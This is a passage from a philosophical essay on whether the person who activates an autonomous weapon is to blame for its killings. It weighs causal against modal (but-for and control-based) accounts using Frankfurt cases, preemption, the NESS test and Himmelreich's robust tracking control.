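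A defender of the causal analysis could avoid this result by denying that either activator produced a killing. If Champagne is right that an autonomous robot's acts are causally uncoupled from its origin, the process that produces a killing starts with the robot's decision. Ruth's pulse then produced only a running robot, so the wiring of the switch no longer matters. The modal analysis would then be a real rival to the causal one, since both killings would depend on acts that didn't produce them.

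But this needs an explanation of how a decision stops production. If the decision results from the robot's software and what its cameras pick up, it looks like one more link in the process. Production is transitive, so whatever helps to produce the decision would also help to produce what the decision produces. If the decision is undetermined, Hall's analysis doesn't settle whether anything before it helps to produce what follows, because the analysis assumes deterministic laws. Courts have rules about decisions that come between an act and a harm, but those rules don't settle this metaphysical question.

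Even if the wiring is irrelevant, removing an obstacle can mean different things. Suppose somebody else has already switched on a robot, it has decided to attack the soldiers, and only a locked hangar door is stopping it. Omar opens the door. He removes an obstacle, just as he does when he lifts the block, but here the threat already existed, whereas lifting the block turns an inert machine into a threat.

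Opening the door isn't necessarily the lesser wrong. If Omar knows the robot has decided to kill, he is more than an activator normally is aware of the danger, since an activator normally knows only that a killing is possible. If he knows nothing about the robot and is just opening the hangar for the day, he may not be to blame at all. His blame seems to depend far more on what he knows than on whether he started the threat or released it.

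### Judge Tally's telegram

The legal philosopher Michael Moore accepts much of what the modal analysis needs. According to *Moore, Causation, Counterfactuals, and Responsibility* (2003), he denies that causation can be defined in terms of counterfactuals but thinks they may still be a critical part of assessing responsibility. In his book *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), he holds that an omission is an absence and causes nothing, but that people can be responsible for a harm because they could have prevented it and didn't.

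Mumford and Anjum, in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate this with the story of Spider-Man. Soon after Peter Parker gains his powers, he lets a thief run past him, and the thief later kills his uncle. Peter didn't shoot anyone, so if he is responsible for the death, it's because he could easily have stopped the thief, which would have saved his uncle.

*For What Must We Pay?* (Moore 2003) describes a view that gives a reason to think dependence matters. On this view, people have at least a duty not to make the world worse than it would have been without their actions, and the bad states of affairs that would not have existed but for what they did count against them. This is close to the premise that the argument for the modal analysis needs, but it has the same problem, because it also counts the outcome against everyone else whose actions were necessary for it.

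Moore thinks that some double preventions cause harms, while others are only things that harms depend on. Schaffer objected that if absences can't be causes, then beheadings don't cause deaths, because cutting off a head kills by stopping the blood that would have kept the brain alive. Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, replies that beheading is one of the double preventions that do cause harm. The difference has to do with how close the double prevention is to the harm or to the state that causes it. He admits he has no very satisfying account of closeness, but takes some comfort from the fact that Thomas Nagel kept the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it despite a similar difficulty.

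Moore uses an Alabama case from 1894 to explain what follows for responsibility. The Skeltons were about to attack a man named Ross, and a telegram was on its way to warn him. Judge Tally had the telegram stopped, and the Skeltons shot Ross dead. Moore thinks Tally was responsible for the death, but less so than the Skeltons. He then changes the story so that Tally sends the warning himself, has second thoughts and stops it. Moore thinks this Tally is no more responsible than anyone else who could have saved Ross and did nothing, since he has only taken back his own help.

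Schaffer rejects this ranking, writing in a passage Moore quotes that disconnections create "(full-fledged) moral responsibility for their outcomes". Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, also objects that using dependence in place of causation for omissions and preventions leads to counterintuitive results. He doesn't believe causation matters to what criminals deserve, but grants for the sake of argument that it does.

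The two robots produce a counterintuitive result of this kind. Ruth, with her pulse robot, seems to be a cause of the killing. Omar lifted a block, so his responsibility may be of Tally's weaker sort, unless his act was close enough to count as causing. It was very close to the start of the processor, but the killing came a week later and far away. Which closeness matters depends on whether a running robot is already "the state causing the harm", and Moore's remarks on closeness don't settle that.

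The altered Tally story creates a further problem. Suppose Omar switched on the block robot this morning, put the block back when he went to lunch and lifted it again afterwards. If lifting it only took back his own protection, he would be no more responsible for what the robot did that afternoon than a passerby who could have put the block back, which can't be right. Moore could reply that Omar had created the danger himself by switching the robot on, so he wasn't protecting anyone from an independent danger. This is a good reply, but as in the hangar door case, it relies on who created the threat and not on a difference between causing and dependence.

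So Moore's view only partly helps Champagne and Tonkens. It allows blame to rest on dependence without causation, but in Tally's case dependence brings less responsibility than causing does, and they want "quite a bit of blame" to fall on the activator. The view also applies to people who did nothing. If a technician watched the robot start up and could have shut it down, or a superior could have canceled the flight, the killing depends on their omissions as much as on the activator's act.

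### Xanthippe becomes a widow

In 2013, Champagne and Tonkens called the tie between a voucher and a robot's acts "noncausal". Philosophers do recognize dependences that aren't causal. In a standard example, Socrates dies in prison and his wife Xanthippe becomes a widow. She would not have become one then if he had lived, but she was a widow from the moment he died, wherever she was, and no signal had to travel from the prison to her. Jaegwon Kim's *Noncausal connections* (1974) treats her widowhood as depending on his death without being an effect of it.

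The example is awkward for Lewis, who holds that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation. A defender of Lewis could deny that becoming a widow is an event. According to the Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008), Paul Helm argued for this in 1975 because only Xanthippe's relation to Socrates changed, and nothing in Xanthippe herself. A defender could also deny that the widowing is distinct from the death. Neither reply is plausible for the activation and the killing, which are two ordinary events at different times. So Kim's example does not support the idea that the killing depends on the activation in a merely noncausal way.

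The comparison with Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, does fit the voucher's moral standing. Suppose that Ruth vouched for her robot before she switched it on, and that she is asleep at home when it kills someone. At that moment she becomes answerable for a death, though no effect of the killing has reached her and she may not find out until morning. Her new standing presupposes that she vouched, as Xanthippe's widowhood presupposes that she married. Ruth's standing depends on the killing, whereas the dependence that might be causal is between her pressing the switch and the killing.

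Champagne and Tonkens's "noncausal imputation" describes well how the killing changes Ruth's standing. But she could still have caused the killing, so the description doesn't show that blame is possible without a causal link. If a poisoner's victim dies three days later, the poisoner becomes a murderer at that moment, even if he's asleep in another city. This change is as noncausal as Xanthippe's becoming a widow, yet he becomes a murderer only because he caused the death.

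Xanthippe, by contrast, needn't have done anything to Socrates except marry him, and someone who vouched for the robot but never touched it is in a similar position. If Ruth deserves blame as the poisoner does, it must be because of what she did when she pressed the switch.

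## A second person ready to press the switch

Suppose Ruth vouches for an autonomous robot and presses the switch, and a week later the robot bombs the surrendering soldiers. Her colleague Omar was standing beside a second switch. If Ruth had refused, he would have vouched for the robot and pressed his switch a minute later, and the robot would have made the same decision. The killing would have happened without Ruth, so on the modal analysis she isn't to blame for it. Yet she seems just as much to blame as if she had been alone in the room.

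Nobody in this story breaks the blank check rule, because Omar would have vouched too. So enforcing the rule more strictly can't make the killing depend on Ruth again.

Champagne and Tonkens can answer this objection because they write that nothing would have happened if "a human", rather than a particular person, had not willingly vouched. That is still true, since the robot would have stayed off if nobody had volunteered. But this counterfactual doesn't distinguish Ruth from everyone else who was willing. She differs from them because she actually vouched and pressed the switch, which is a fact about what happened, not about what would have happened.

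It also matters that the robot would have decided the same way if Omar had switched it on. If its decisions depend on genuine chance, it might have spared the soldiers. Lewis holds that there may be no true answer to whether a chance event would have happened without some earlier act. The but-for claim fails here too, because we can say at most that the killing might not have happened without Ruth.

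### Jones and Black

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" rely on this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020).

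Frankfurt starts with a man, Jones, who has decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts purely from fear, so he isn't responsible for the act. In another, he would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

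A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt adds Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide and act as Black wishes. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

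Frankfurt's reason is that Black's readiness doesn't help to explain what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Frankfurt sees no reason to give Black any weight in judging Jones. He replaces the old principle with a weaker one, that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

The main reply is that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom". As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a hesitation or a brain state. Whether Jones gives that sign is up to him, so he has a slight alternative. Frankfurt's defenders answer that the power to blush or twitch is too slight to make anyone responsible for anything. The dispute continues, and Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends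 the requirement that the person could have acted otherwise on at least one occasion. Even some philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism reject Frankfurt's argument for that view, and *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls it a bad one.

Ruth's case doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Nobody would have forced her to press the switch, so she was fully able to refuse. Omar's presence meant only that her refusal wouldn't have saved the soldiers. So someone who thinks that Black's presence excuses Jones can still blame Ruth.

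But Frankfurt's reasoning does apply to Ruth. If Omar had been at home that day, she would have pressed the switch for the same reasons, and this would have led to the bombing in the same way. The only relevant difference is that the but-for claim would have been true. So the modal analysis makes her blame depend on a fact that didn't influence what she did or what resulted from it.

### One switch, two switches, two keys

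Philosophers call a case like this, with a substitute waiting, "preemption" because Ruth acts before Omar. Suppose instead that Ruth and Omar press their switches at the same instant, and either press would have been enough to start the robot. *Causation As Influence*, one of Lewis's later papers, reserves "overdetermination" for symmetrical cases like this. In a third arrangement, the robot starts only if Ruth and Omar each turn a key.

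If Omar is ready to press his switch should Ruth not press hers, neither of them is a but-for cause of the killing. It would have happened without Ruth's press, because Omar would have pressed his switch, and without Omar's readiness, because Ruth acted first. The result is the same when they press together, since either press would have been enough. If the robot needs two keys, one held by each of them, it stays off if either refuses, so each person's turning a key is a but-for condition.

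These results are hard to accept. Armies use two keys as a precaution because this gives each person a veto. It's reasonable to criticize both key holders for not using their vetoes. But it would be odd if two people who both pressed were blameless because the precaution had been removed and one press was enough.

Applying the test to Ruth and Omar together fixes the case in which both press, since the robot would have stayed off if neither had. Sartorio (2023) discusses such cases, in which people who haven't coordinated make a difference together although none of them does individually. When Omar is only a waiting substitute, however, the joint test doesn't distinguish his readiness from Ruth's act, because the killing would have happened unless both had been unwilling. Omar's readiness may reflect badly on him, but he didn't switch the robot on.

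### A bombing one minute later

A defender of the modal analysis could say that Omar would have brought about a different killing. He would have pressed the switch a minute later, so the bombs might have fallen a minute later. Lewis makes a similar point about Socrates. If Socrates had escaped from prison and a lion had eaten him, he would still have died, but his death would have been a different event. On this view, this particular bombing depends on Ruth even if some bombing was inevitable.

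This repair is purely modal, but it implicates far too many people. Suppose a guard blocks the runway for an hour before soldiers drag him away. The bombing then happens an hour later than it would have, so that particular bombing depends on the guard as much as on Ruth, even though he only gave the victims another hour of life.

The repair also fails if the robot always waits for dawn before attacking, because the bombing would then have been the same in every detail whoever had pressed the switch. Lewis accepts that you can kill someone even if another killer standing by would otherwise have caused "the very same death". And when Ruth and Omar press together, removing one press needn't change anything that happens afterwards.

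The description of the bombing could instead include Ruth. A bombing by a robot whose switch Ruth had pressed could not have happened unless she had pressed it. But this would still be true if her switch had been disconnected and Omar's had started the robot. To exclude that case, we have to add that her press started the robot, which is the kind of causal claim the modal analysis was supposed to avoid.

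The finely described event also may not be the one that matters. *The Inevitable* discusses Robert Heinaman's account of responsibility for consequences understood as universals instead of particulars. Here the particular is this bombing at this moment, and the universal is that the soldiers die in a bombing, which could happen in several ways. The relatives are presumably grieving over the deaths, not their exact timing, and with Omar ready to press the switch, the soldiers were going to die anyway.

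### Following the current

Lewis designed his chains of dependent steps for preemption. Suppose Omar leaves as soon as he sees Ruth press her switch, and a moment later current flows through its wire. The current depends on her press, because without it Omar would have used the other switch and her wire would have carried no current. The killing depends on the current, because if the current had failed to flow, Omar would already have been leaving and the robot would have stayed off. So Ruth caused the killing in two steps, although it would have happened without her. No such chain connects Omar's readiness to the killing.

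The second step holds on Lewis's account because the closest worlds without the current are normally ones where everything goes as it actually did until just before the current should have flowed. In those worlds Ruth still presses, and something goes wrong in the wiring. Someone might object that if no current had flowed, Ruth wouldn't have pressed, so Omar would have. Lewis rejects this way of reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause.

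The chain breaks if Omar is more careful and stays until the robot has taken off, ready to press his own switch if it doesn't. The killing then no longer depends on the current in Ruth's wire, because if the current had failed, Omar would have noticed and pressed his switch. The killing does depend on later events, such as the robot being in the air three days afterwards, but those would have happened without Ruth's current too. So no event in between connects her to the killing as the theory requires.

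According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory quite radically. Goh (2020) explains that, on the later version, one event causes another if altering the first in various ways would have altered the second, or if a chain of such influences connects them. In *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, Jovanovic (2025) argues that this theory can deal with Frankfurt's cases because they involve stepwise influence. Jovanovic finds a counterexample from Ned Hall harder to answer because it lacks this pattern.

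None of this settles the case where Ruth and Omar press the switch together. Lewis set symmetrical cases aside in 1973, calling them useless as tests because he had no firm opinions about them.

This repair is partly modal, because each link in one of Lewis's chains is a counterfactual. But the chain has to run through events that really happened, and Lewis offered it as an analysis of causation. So if such a chain is what makes Ruth blameworthy for the killing, she is to blame because she caused it.

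### Three people lift a tree

Legal theorists have another way of handling overdetermination, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that all obtained and were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt Richard Wright's 1988 formulation in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* and trace the test to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work of 1959.

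In their example, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. No single walker is necessary for the rescue, but each belongs to a pair that is enough to lift the trunk, and neither member of that pair is enough alone. So all three count as causes.

When Ruth and Omar press the switch together, both presses pass this test. Ruth's press and a working robot are enough for the robot to start, but a working robot alone isn't, and the same is true of Omar's press. When starting the robot takes two keys, both turns belong to the same sufficient set, so both pass. When Omar is only waiting to press if Ruth doesn't, Ruth's press passes, and Omar's can't be a cause because it never happened.

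If nothing determines an autonomous robot's decision, though, switching the robot on isn't enough for a killing, even together with everything else that was true at the time. Adding the decision makes this set of conditions sufficient, but the press may then no longer be a necessary part of it, because an armed robot that is already in the air and decides to bomb doesn't need anyone to press the switch.

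Braham and van Hees's use of game theory suggests a solution. They represent a situation as a game in which each player adopts a strategy. If the robot counts as a player whose strategy is "bomb the soldiers if switched on", that strategy isn't sufficient for a bombing by itself, but it is sufficient together with Ruth's press.

Conditional strategies create a problem for the NESS test. Braham and van Hees describe one assassin who poisons a victim in the morning and another who plans to shoot the victim that afternoon unless he sees signs of poison. The second assassin's plan guarantees the death, so the test counts him as a cause even though he never fires. Omar's plan to press the switch if Ruth doesn't would make him a cause of the killing in the same way. Braham and van Hees call this result counterintuitive and recommend applying the test to what people actually did, in a model that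 shows the order of their moves. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) agrees with the general idea of their approach but criticizes how they formulate it, including their choice of game theory over causal models.

NESS uses the modal notions of necessity and sufficiency, but it isn't the repair the modal analysis needs. The test is whether Ruth's press was necessary for the sufficiency of some set, not whether it was necessary for the killing. Every member of the set must also have obtained, and the case of the assassins shows the problem with counting unused plans. Braham and van Hees present NESS as an account of actual causation, and in their theory a person who fails the test isn't responsible for the outcome.

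### Two workers and a leak

All these repairs are meant to show that Ruth is individually connected to the killing. Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that responsibility doesn't always need an individual causal connection. In her example, a chemical is leaking at a plant and will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press buttons A and B at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each knows what to do but decides to keep reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press B, but the button sticks. The worker in charge of A again keeps reading.

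Sartorio's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When there are two workers, the one in charge of A is responsible for the explosion.
2. When B sticks, the failure to press A doesn't cause the explosion.
3. If it doesn't cause the explosion when B sticks, it doesn't cause it when there are two workers either.
4. Nothing else that the worker did or failed to do caused the explosion.
5. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it.

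Sartorio supports step 1 by pointing out that otherwise each worker's misconduct would excuse the other's, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people behaved badly. Step 3 relies on the idea that it makes no causal difference whether a person or a machine failed at B. If two rocks hit a window together, my rock did the same thing whether a person or a catapult threw the other one.

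Step 2 is the most disputable, because with B stuck, pressing A would have achieved nothing. If the failure to press A still counts as a cause because pressing A would have prevented the explosion had B worked, then a person who doesn't swim out to a drowning child causes the child's death even if sharks would have made a rescue impossible. Sartorio thinks this reasoning would eventually make every omission a cause of everything that follows it, so failing to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin could cause the death of a plant in Argentina.

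Sartorio concludes that the workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. She compares it to offending someone by not clapping after a concert, where the offense comes from the failure to bring the hands together, not from the stillness of either hand. Each worker shares responsibility for the joint failure. In her view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, but that cause needn't be their own act or omission.

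A defender of the causal analysis can use the NESS test to reject step 2. The leak and the failure to press A were together enough for an explosion, whatever happened at B, and the leak alone wasn't. So the failure to press A was a cause in both versions. But the test also makes the bystander's failure to swim out to the child a cause of the drowning, despite the sharks. Someone who thinks that events have many causes, most of which deserve no blame, can probably accept this, provided that something other than a lack of causation explains why the sharks excuse the bystander.

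Even if Sartorio's argument succeeds, it doesn't help the modal analysis. The explosion didn't depend on either worker individually, because pressing only one button would not have prevented it. If the workers are responsible, then someone can be responsible for an outcome without individually causing it or being individually necessary for it. Her view does suggest that when Ruth and Omar press together, the killing depends on the fact that at least one of them pressed, and they share responsibility for that fact.

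### What Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed

Frankfurt's case suggests that responsibility depends on how an act actually came about. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility need not require control, but denies that this shows responsibility is compatible with determinism. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a full theory in a 1998 book. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, which depends on the actual sequence of events, and not regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise.

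People have guidance control over an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and suitably responsive to reasons. Jones has guidance control because he acts on his ordinary deliberation, which would have responded to a good enough reason to act differently if Black had not interfered. Hypnosis by Black would have been a different mechanism, so the possibility of it doesn't undermine Jones's guidance control.

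For outcomes, Fischer and Ravizza also require the process leading from the person's movements to the outcome to be sensitive to those movements. To check this, they hold the actual process fixed and ignore any event that didn't happen but would have started another process with the same result. Omar's press is such an event. Once we ignore it, the robot would have stayed off if Ruth had refused, so the killing depends on her again.

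This is probably the best repair for cases with a waiting substitute, and it works even if Omar stays to watch the takeoff. The repair is a counterfactual, but we can evaluate it only after finding out whose press actually started the robot. When both press together, Omar's press did happen, so there is nothing to ignore. A defender has to consider Ruth's process separately from Omar's, which again requires identifying what each of them actually started.

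The drowning child example comes from Fischer and Ravizza, who think the bystander is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the death. This is consistent with blaming Ruth, even though neither she nor the bystander could have prevented the death, because Omar would have started a new process leading to the killing, whereas the sharks would only have blocked a rescue from a danger that was already there. Similarly, a technician who ignores an abort button, not knowing that it is disconnected, is to blame for not trying to stop the robot but not for what it goes on to do.

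### "If I hadn't, someone else would have"

On the plain modal analysis, Ruth can escape blame for the killing by pointing out that Omar was ready to press the switch. Omar can escape it too, because he never pressed it. An army could therefore protect all its activators from blame by giving each of them a willing substitute. The more eager its staff were to start robots, the fewer of them would be to blame. This would also weaken the deterrent that Champagne and Tonkens hope for, because the threat of blame keeps a robot in storage only if it deters the substitutes as well.

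Ruth is right that Omar would have pressed the switch if she hadn't, but on the causal analysis this doesn't change what she caused. The NESS test gives this result, and so do Lewis's causal chains when they connect her to the killing. Under Fischer and Ravizza's rule, we ignore what Omar would have done.

Ruth's motives may still matter. Frankfurt remarks that it would be disingenuous to plead that an act was unavoidable when you know that isn't why you did it. If Ruth learned about Omar only after pressing the switch, his readiness can't have been her reason. She could honestly cite it if she knew about him and pressed because refusing seemed pointless. But Frankfurt's revised principle doesn't excuse her even then, because she could have refused.

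Braham and van Hees describe two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment, where the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper couldn't have prevented the death by refusing to fire, but Braham and van Hees hold him responsible because he could have avoided being one of its causes. They say the same of herders who ruin a common pasture by grazing too many animals, although no herder could have saved it alone. Their theory's modal condition is that the person could have avoided contributing to the harm, even if they couldn't have prevented it. Ruth meets this condition whether or not Omar is ready to press the switch.

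The alternative also has to be one that others could reasonably demand. Braham and van Hees don't blame a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint for the bank robbery the thief then uses it in. If refusing would have led to Ruth's death, she would have a good excuse, but that excuse would not depend on Omar.

Omar's readiness can also matter because it changes what would happen if Ruth refused. Suppose he would have sent the robot over a crowded town, while she kept it over open country. Pressing the switch may then have been right, because it saved lives. That would justify her act, but the act would be no less a cause of the soldiers' deaths. If Omar would have been exactly as careful as she was, she saved no one and can say only that refusing would have done no good. Whether that is enough depends on whether people have a reason to stay out of a killing they can't prevent.

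## A drone sent to patrol: control over a risk and control over a killing

The but-for claim covers what would have happened if Ruth hadn't pressed the switch, but not whether pressing it would reliably have led to a killing. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines a kind of control that covers both, and his account is the closest in this debate to a worked-out modal one.

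Sparrow argued that commanders aren't responsible for an autonomous weapon's decisions because they don't control those decisions. Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. He replies that the commander controls whether to expose people to a risk, and that this is enough to meet the requirement. By "responsible" he often means answerable, and he treats control as only part of what makes someone responsible.

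### The compound and the patrol

Himmelreich calls his notion "robust tracking control". A person has it over an outcome if there is an order they can give for which two conditionals are true:

1. If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If they didn't give the order, the outcome would occur in no relevantly similar situation.

"Order" is a loose term here, so pressing a switch can count as giving one. The two conditionals together are sufficient for control, but he doesn't say whether they are necessary.

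In Himmelreich's simplest case, a commander orders an autonomous drone to bomb an enemy compound at a set time, and it does. The drone is reliable, so it would bomb the compound in any similar situation where the commander gave the order, and it would not bomb the compound without the order. The commander therefore controls the bombing without carrying it out. Himmelreich assumes that no two officers are in charge of the same thing, which rules out a second commander waiting to give the same order. So his account doesn't try to solve the problem of Omar and the second switch.

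In the next case, the commander tells the drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. The drone finds a target that it must attack immediately or not at all. It correctly identifies the target as legitimate and bombs it. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs this target, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to bomb a different target or none.

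Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes of the patrol. In the particular outcome, the commander deploys the drone and it bombs this target. In the probabilistic outcome, the commander deploys the drone and it bombs some target or none. He treats each outcome as a set of possible worlds, and the second set contains the first. The commander controls the probabilistic outcome because it occurs if and only if the commander gives the order.

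### Three claims that can't all be true

Many people will want to say that the commander is responsible for the bombing that actually happened. Himmelreich shows what this commits them to by listing three claims that are jointly inconsistent:

1. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs this target.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of this target.

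Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control is less demanding than Himmelreich's kind of control. Himmelreich thinks the commander would have guidance control over the particular bombing, so Fischer and Ravizza's view conflicts with the first claim. Several groups reject the second. Believers in moral luck hold that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when they can't control it. Others think people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes. Tracing theorists hold that a person can be responsible for something outside their control if it traces back to an earlier act they did control.

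Himmelreich rejects the third claim. He agrees that the commander is responsible, but doubts that we can tell from our intuitions exactly what the commander is responsible for. The commander's action was to take a risk, so the victims can reasonably demand to know why the commander took it.

Champagne and Tonkens would have to reject the second claim, because they blame the activator for the killing while admitting that she can't steer the robot.

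### Two victims and a failed rescue

Himmelreich supports his answer with the case of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that, once started, will kill exactly one of them at random. The killer starts it, and the first victim dies. He controlled only whether one of them would die, not which one, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich infers that control over the broader outcome is enough to support the killer's responsibility. He also says it would make no difference if the killer had hoped the other victim would die.

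He concedes that the killer has bad intentions and that a commander may have good ones. But the cases also differ because the machine is certain to kill somebody, so the killer controls whether there is a death, while the patrolling drone may bomb nobody. For a closer comparison, suppose that the machine picks at random between killing the first victim, killing the second and killing neither. The killer starts it and the first victim dies. The killer controls only whether the two potential victims face a chance of death, but he still seems responsible.

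This supports Himmelreich's verdict on the killer, but it makes control look less important. With the modified machine, the killer has no more control over the death than the commander has over the bombing. He is so clearly blameworthy because he exposed two people to a serious chance of death with no justification. A commander or an activator may have had a justification, and their control over the risk doesn't settle whether they did.

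In Himmelreich's last case, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the attempt is risky. It fails, and the climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich thinks the commander must answer for the decision even if it was a good one, and is to blame if it was negligent or reckless. So people can be responsible for a result that is the opposite of what they wanted.

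Only the ranger's death passes the but-for test, because the ranger would have lived if the commander had given no order, whereas the climber would have died anyway. On the plain modal analysis, the commander could therefore be to blame for the ranger's death but not for the climber's. However, the climber's family can also fairly ask why the commander chose to run the rescue as he did, so answerability seems to extend further than the but-for test.

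Himmelreich then returns to the surrendering soldiers. In his version the drone mistakes them for legitimate targets, while in Sparrow's the weapon attacks them knowingly. He thinks the commander's position is the same either way, because a commander who deploys the weapon accepts the risk that it will act on a bad intention as well as the risk that it will make a mistake. As for knowledge, anyone can foresee that the weapon might make a mistake, and he thinks the same reasoning should cover bad intentions.

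### What Ruth controls

Ruth has vouched for her robot and pressed the switch. If Omar is at home, she lacks robust tracking control over the killing. The second conditional is true, because the robot kills nobody in any relevantly similar situation where she doesn't press the switch, but the first is false, because in some similar situations she presses it and the robot guards the soldiers or never meets them.

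Champagne and Tonkens concede this when they write that accepting responsibility for an autonomous robot is "insufficient to steer" it. Their modal claim is only the second conditional, half of what Himmelreich requires for control.

Calderonio uses the same half to answer Sparrow, arguing that the commander has control because he could choose whether to activate the weapon, and that nothing would have happened if he hadn't activated it. Calderonio adds that a machine always needs someone to start it, whereas children eventually leave their parents' care. This is a good reason to think the second conditional will stay true, but it has no bearing on the first, because a robot that needs someone to start it is no easier to steer once it is running.

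List and Menzies's theory of causation shows what the missing half contributes. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, they say that one property makes a difference to another if the second is present in all relevantly similar situations with the first and absent in all those without it. They imagine a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 milligrams or more and does nothing at lower doses. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking more than 50 milligrams was necessary for her recovery but didn't make the difference, because patients who take 100 stay ill. Switching on the robot, like taking more than 50 milligrams, is necessary for the outcome but too unspecific to account for it.

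This bears on whether the modal analysis is just a causal analysis in different words. On Lewis's theory it is, since the but-for claim is enough for causation between distinct events. Lewis also holds that no world is as close to the actual one as the actual world itself. If Ruth pressed and the robot killed, "if she pressed, it would kill" is then automatically true, and only the second conditional needs checking. List and Menzies reject this feature of Lewis's account. They allow slightly different worlds to count as equally close, so the first conditional can be false even though both events happened. On their theory, the activation isn't a difference-making cause of the killing, and "modally instead of causally" expresses a real contrast. (They set probabilistic causation aside, so a robot whose decisions nothing determines isn't the sort of case they designed the theory for.)

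But the contrast doesn't help the modal analysis much. The activator's link to the killing is only one of the two conditions for causing it, and the other isn't met. Someone who thinks that causing a death matters to blame will want to know why meeting only one condition should matter as much.

The result also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, which Himmelreich's definition doesn't specify. If the robot's decision follows from its software and what its cameras see, we could count only situations with the same software and the same view of the road. Pressing the switch would then lead to the bombing every time, and Ruth would control it. If we count too many situations, even the commander who orders the bombing of the compound doesn't control it, because the drone's engine occasionally fails. Himmelreich needs a standard that excludes situations where the engine fails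 but includes those where the drone chooses differently, and there may be a good one. Choosing a standard is a little easier for a robot with something close to free will, since the same software and the same view could still lead to different decisions.

### Some target or none

On Himmelreich's account, Ruth does control the probabilistic outcome, which is that she switches the robot on and it kills somebody or nobody. But any robot kills somebody or nobody, so adding this to "she switches the robot on" excludes no possible world. Control over the probabilistic outcome is therefore just control over deployment.

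Himmelreich's wording confirms this. When he returns to the surrendering soldiers, he describes the probabilistic outcome as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", and mentions only in a note that it includes deploying the drone. Without that condition, the outcome would also occur if the drone stayed in its hangar, because it would bomb no targets. The second conditional would then be false, and the commander would not control the outcome.

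The outcome that a commander deploys a drone and it bombs some target or none also doesn't specify a risk. It occurs even when a commander sends up an unarmed drone to take photographs. That commander has the same control over the outcome as the commander of an armed drone, but has exposed nobody to a bombing.

Another of Himmelreich's formulations gives a better version. If the commander gives the order, the drone *might* bomb some targets, and otherwise it will bomb none. The outcome could then be a real chance of a bombing. Launching an armed drone creates this chance and leaving it in the hangar avoids it, so both conditionals are true. The camera drone no longer counts, because launching it creates no such chance.

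Control over a risk, understood this way, requires slightly more than control over deployment, because the machine must also be dangerous. But the activator may have had no part in making it dangerous, so her own contribution is still the decision to switch it on. Whether she knew about the danger and had good enough reasons to accept it are further questions about knowledge and fault. Almost any machine has some chance of killing someone, and Himmelreich lists how improbable an outcome may be among the questions he hasn't answered.

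His reply to Sparrow still has some value. If the objection is that the commander controlled nothing relevant, he can fairly answer that the commander controlled whether an armed machine searched for targets. But this answer requires only that the commander chose to send the machine.

### The risk and the deaths

Even if Ruth is responsible for taking a risk, the soldiers' relatives may want someone to be responsible for the deaths. By Himmelreich's own definition, there is still a responsibility gap, because the drone can't be responsible for bombing the soldiers, a human pilot would have been responsible, and Himmelreich denies that the commander is.

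Himmelreich suggests a possible answer, which is that "the killer is responsible for the first victim's death" may be true, depending on what such sentences mean, even if the killer's control over the broader outcome is what makes it true. The commander could be responsible for the bombing in the same way. But if he is, it's hard to see what Himmelreich denies by rejecting the third claim of his trilemma.

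He also says he isn't claiming that outcomes affect how responsible someone is. Suppose Ruth and Omar each switch on an identical robot in identical circumstances. Hers bombs the soldiers, while his patrols an empty valley for a year and comes home. They took the same risk, so responsibility for the risk gives no reason to treat them differently. There is something fair about treating them alike, but Champagne and Tonkens hold that an activator is to blame only once her robot does something bad, so they can't replace blame for the killing with responsibility for the risk without giving up part of their view.

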